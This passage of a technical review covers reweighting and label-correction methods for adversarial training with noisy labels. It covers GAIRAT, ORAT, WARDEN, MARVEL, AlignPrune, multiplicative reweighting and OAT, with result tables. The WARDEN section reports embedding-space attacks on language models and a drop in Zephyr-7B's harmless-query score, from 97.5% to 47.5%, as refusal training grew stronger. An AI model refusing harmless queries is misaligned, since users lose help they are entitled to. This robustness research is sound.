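|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 25.54 | 24.34 | 23.06 | 30.76 | 30.40 |
| GAIRAT | 25.52 | 22.15 | 20.57 | 30.85 | 15.61 |
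| MAIL | 27.74 | 21.90 | 18.95 | 26.41 | 15.29 |
| Relabelling by κ and loss | 24.51 | 24.12 | 22.29 | 26.02 | 25.86 |
| ORAT | 27.76 | 24.70 | 23.35 | 31.52 | 32.47 |

GAIRAT and MAIL do badly against the stronger attacks, as expected if they give much of their weight to mislabelled examples. However, both methods also trail plain adversarial training on clean data, and Hu and colleagues report no results for them without noise. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the deficit comes from wrong labels.

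ORAT's advantage under AutoAttack is only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 but 2.3 points on CIFAR-100. On clean data, it was better than plain adversarial training against CW by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 points on CIFAR-100. Tuning alone could produce a small gain, because Hu and colleagues chose k and m by grid search, and ORAT reduces to plain adversarial training when k = n and m = 0.

The symmetric-noise experiments also have unusually weak baselines. With 10% of CIFAR-10's labels wrong, the standard accuracy of ordinary training fell from about 92% to 62%. Horváth and colleagues measured a fall of only about six points with a different network. Something besides the wrong labels may have harmed training.

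### Giving the largest losses more weight

By contrast, WARDEN, a method for language models, gives more weight to the examples with the highest losses. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues introduced it in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (May 2026). Each training example contains a harmful prompt, a desired response and an undesired one. The attack perturbs the prompt's embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent its words.

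WARDEN uses distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares for the worst reweighting of the data within a set distance. If P weights all examples equally and Q is any other weighting, the basic objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\sum_i Q_i\,\ell_i,\qquad Q_i\propto e^{\ell_i/\tau}$$

The radius ρ limits how far the example weights Q can move from equal weights. The worst-case weights are exponential in the loss. WARDEN adds a small penalty for numerical stability and adapts τ during training. A smaller τ concentrates more weight on the examples with the largest losses.

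The four two-class examples from the earlier comparison of weighting rules receive the following shares of the weight. ORAT drops one example at each end, and τ is 1.

| Example | Loss | ORAT | KL weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.02 | 0% | 0.7% |
| Near the boundary | 0.64 | 50% | 1.2% |
| Misclassified | 1.31 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Probably mislabelled | 5.01 | 0% | 95.7% |

KL weighting treats a high loss as a sign of weakness in the model, not a mistake in the data. If someone mislabels a harmless question as harmful and gives a refusal as the desired response, a helpful model will have a high loss on it, so WARDEN will train the model especially hard to refuse that question.

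The radius limits the damage. If a share r of the examples is mislabelled, their total weight q must satisfy

$$q\log\frac{q}{r}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-r}\;\le\;\rho$$

When 10% of the labels are wrong, the mislabelled examples' share of the total weight, q, can reach about 26% at ρ = 0.1 and about 50% at ρ = 0.5. GAIRAT gave mislabelled examples 27% of the weight in the earlier batch, which also had 10% wrong labels.

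Zhang, Birrell and colleagues found that a radius of about 0.1 worked best in their test on Mistral-7B. They suggest that larger values put too much weight on a few high-loss examples. When they added WARDEN to CAPO, an existing training method, on that model, the average success rate of four types of attack fell from 44.1% to 20.6%. The score on 40 harmless queries fell only from 97.5% to 95%.

On another model, Zephyr-7B, the same change lowered attack success from 22.6% to 12.1% but also cut the harmless-query score from 97.5% to 47.5%. Stronger training on refusals can make a model refuse too much even when every label is right, so wrong labels did not necessarily cause the drop in the harmless-query score. The study did not test noisy labels, so the effect of KL weighting on mislabelled prompts remains unmeasured.

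### Judging an example over many epochs

A single large loss or negative margin can come from a hard image as easily as from a wrong label. Lin and Bradic (2021), in *Learning to Combat Noisy Labels via Classification Margins*, therefore wait for a run of errors. After a warm-up period, their method, MARVEL, permanently removes an image if its logit margin has been negative for W epochs in a row:

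$$w_{t+1}=\mathbf 1\Big[\max_{0\le i<W} m_{t-i}>0\Big]\cdot\mathbf 1\big[w_t\ne0\big]$$

For example, an image with margins of −4, −4, 0.2 and −4 stays in training when W = 4, because the network classified it correctly once. Its average margin would make it look mislabelled.

MARVEL works especially well when mislabelled examples from a given class all receive the same wrong label. With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels flipped this way, ordinary training with MARVEL reached 89.4% test accuracy, compared with 62.5% for cross-entropy and 58.7% for AUM, the average-margin method. Training on only the correctly labelled images gave 90.1%. This fits the earlier calculation for pair flipping, in which the sign of the margin still identified wrong labels.

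With 80% symmetric noise, MARVEL reached 52.1%, slightly below AUM. Lin and Bradic explain that MARVEL removed so many images that the network had too little left to learn from. On images of cats and dogs with 40% asymmetric noise, it removed about half of the mislabelled images but also up to 15% of the correctly labelled ones. Lin and Bradic's main comparisons all involve wrong labels, so they do not measure how much the method harms training on clean data.

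A second version, MARVEL+, also changes the weights of the remaining images. The weight is 1 at the median margin, falls towards zero below it and is 0.61 for every image above it. This emphasises moderately difficult images but still uses the easy ones, which GAIRAT practically discards. MARVEL+ gained up to about three points on two-class problems but showed no consistent gain on the full CIFAR datasets.

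Lin and Bradic did not test either version with adversarial training. An adversarial version would probably need to use margins at unperturbed inputs. Attacks fool even good CIFAR-10 models on about half of the test images, so removing images with runs of negative margins at perturbed inputs would also discard many correctly labelled ones.

*Beyond Loss Values* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, April 2026) introduces AlignPrune, which scores each image by the correlation between its losses over the last 25 epochs and the average losses on a small, correctly labelled reference set. If the reference losses are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, a hard image with losses of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.2 gets a perfect score of 1. An image whose loss rises from 3.0 to 3.3 and 3.6 gets −1. The score can therefore distinguish images the model is learning slowly from images it is not learning, which is impossible from the size of the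 loss alone.

AlignPrune replaces the loss in methods that choose a new subset of the data every epoch. One of these is InfoBatch, which normally skips some low-loss images. The results for ordinary training on CIFAR-100, pruning about 30% of the data, include:

| Method | Clean labels | Human label errors | 20% symmetric noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 78.2 | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| Fixed random subset | 73.8 | 53.3 | 67.9 |
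| Fixed subset, GraNd | 73.0 | 40.2 | 49.4 |
| Fixed subset, margin | 75.4 | 48.0 | 59.2 |
| InfoBatch | 79.0 | 56.1 | 71.4 |
| InfoBatch with AlignPrune | 79.3 | 59.4 | 71.8 |

The fixed subsets allow a direct comparison between a gradient rule and a margin rule. Both do worse than random selection when labels are wrong, especially the gradient rule. However, Qin and colleagues class this margin rule as an uncertainty score, so unlike the logit margin, it may not use the given label.

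AlignPrune did not reduce accuracy on clean data in this test. Discarding low-scoring images more aggressively generally helped when labels were noisy but lowered accuracy when they were clean, so the best setting depends on the noise. Ten reference images were usually enough, and 20 were enough even with 80% symmetric noise. A reference set chosen automatically from the noisy data also worked. Qin and colleagues did not test the method under attack.

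Multiplicative reweighting is the method in this group with tests in adversarial training. Bar, Koren and Giryes (2021), in *Multiplicative Reweighting for Robust Neural Network Optimization*, give each example the weight

$$w_i=\exp\Big(-\eta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\ell_i^{(s)}\Big)$$

where $\ell_i^{(s)}$ is its loss after epoch s and η sets how quickly the weight falls. This is KL weighting with the sign reversed and the losses added up over time. With η = 0.01, an image with an average loss of 0.2 over 100 epochs has a weight of 0.82, while one with an average loss of 3 has a weight of 0.05. Updating the weights takes one extra forward pass over the data per epoch.

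Bar and colleagues prove that this removes the effect of wrong labels in a simple case. If a one-parameter logistic classifier trains on data with 40% of its labels flipped, ordinary gradient descent ends with 60% confidence in the correct class. With their example weights, confidence approaches 100%, as it does with correct labels.

On CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise, the weights raised accuracy from 69.22% to 90.75%, and on clean data they lowered it by only 0.2 points. With 40% pair flipping, accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 78.51%, probably because the weights depend entirely on the losses, and the losses of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples overlap under this type of noise.

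Bar and colleagues report that the weights also improve TRADES, MAIL, LAS (which learns its attack settings) and Free adversarial training, a faster method that uses each backward pass to update both the perturbation and the network. These results are evidence that lowering the weight of persistently high losses is compatible with adversarial training.

Their theoretical argument for robustness is weaker. It shows that, in one dimension, the weighted average of the input gradients is smaller than the plain average. This result follows directly from giving less weight to high-loss examples, which have the largest gradients. The argument doesn't show that training produces a network with smaller gradients.

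History-based scores can also fail to distinguish hard images from mislabelled ones. Multiplicative reweighting lowers the weight of both, and difficulty-proportional label smoothing softens the labels of both. Rank-disagreement scores have the same problem with images that are hard for every network.

### Correcting labels before training on them

Correcting a wrong label keeps the image and removes the reason for its large loss. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Omnipotent Adversarial Training in the Wild*, use a second network, the oracle, to supply labels for adversarial training. Their method, OAT, repeats these steps every epoch:

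1. Replace a label with the oracle's prediction if the oracle's confidence is above a threshold.
2. Compare each label with the labels of the image's nearest neighbours in the oracle's feature space. If the label matches the most common one among them, treat it as reliable.
3. Train the oracle on the reliable labels, and on all the images with a loss that needs no labels. That loss makes the features of two altered versions of the same image similar.
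4. Use the oracle's predictions as labels to attack the images and train the robust network.

Zhu and colleagues' relabelling rule uses κ and the loss, so it relies on the adversarially trained network's own predictions. OAT's oracle trains without attacks, so it can classify unperturbed images more accurately. Part of its training also uses a label-free loss, which wrong labels cannot corrupt.

The CIFAR-10 results are standard accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, both at the best epoch. Temporal ensembling mixes the given labels with the network's past predictions.

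| Wrong labels | Plain adversarial training | Temporal ensembling | OAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.92 / 47.83 | 82.49 / 50.37 | 83.49 / 48.49 |
| 20% | 79.90 / 46.83 | 80.71 / 49.12 | 83.99 / 48.13 |
| 40% | 74.80 / 44.88 | 77.32 / 46.80 | 83.69 / 48.58 |
| 60% | 66.97 / 40.70 | 65.51 / 42.50 | 83.00 / 48.57 |
| 80% | Did not converge | Did not converge | 82.24 / 48.14 |

OAT's accuracy barely changes as label noise increases. The paper describes the noise as symmetric in one place and asymmetric in another. Symmetric is more likely, because with 80% asymmetric noise most images in an affected class would have the same wrong label, and the oracle would have little chance of finding the right one. OAT may therefore not work as well when people consistently make the same labelling mistake.

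On clean data, OAT is slightly better than plain adversarial training on both measures. Temporal ensembling is more robust than OAT with no noise or 20% noise, and OAT is more robust only at higher noise rates. OAT also avoids most robust overfitting: at the last epoch with 40% noise, its accuracy under AutoAttack is 47.57%, compared with 32.44% for plain adversarial training.

The main practical drawback is having to train a second network, the oracle. Its training requires no attacks, so it should add much less computation than a second adversarially trained network would.

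Label correction could also make margin weighting safer. If 20% of the labels are wrong and each mislabelled image gets 2.67 times the average weight, as in the earlier GAIRAT batch, mislabelled images receive 53% of the total weight. If correction leaves only 2% of labels wrong, the same relative weight gives them 5%. The remaining errors would still matter, because an oracle is most likely to miss wrong labels that look plausible. Li and colleagues test correction with adversarial training that does not use GAIRAT's weights, so their results do not show whether combining correction with those weights improves robustness.
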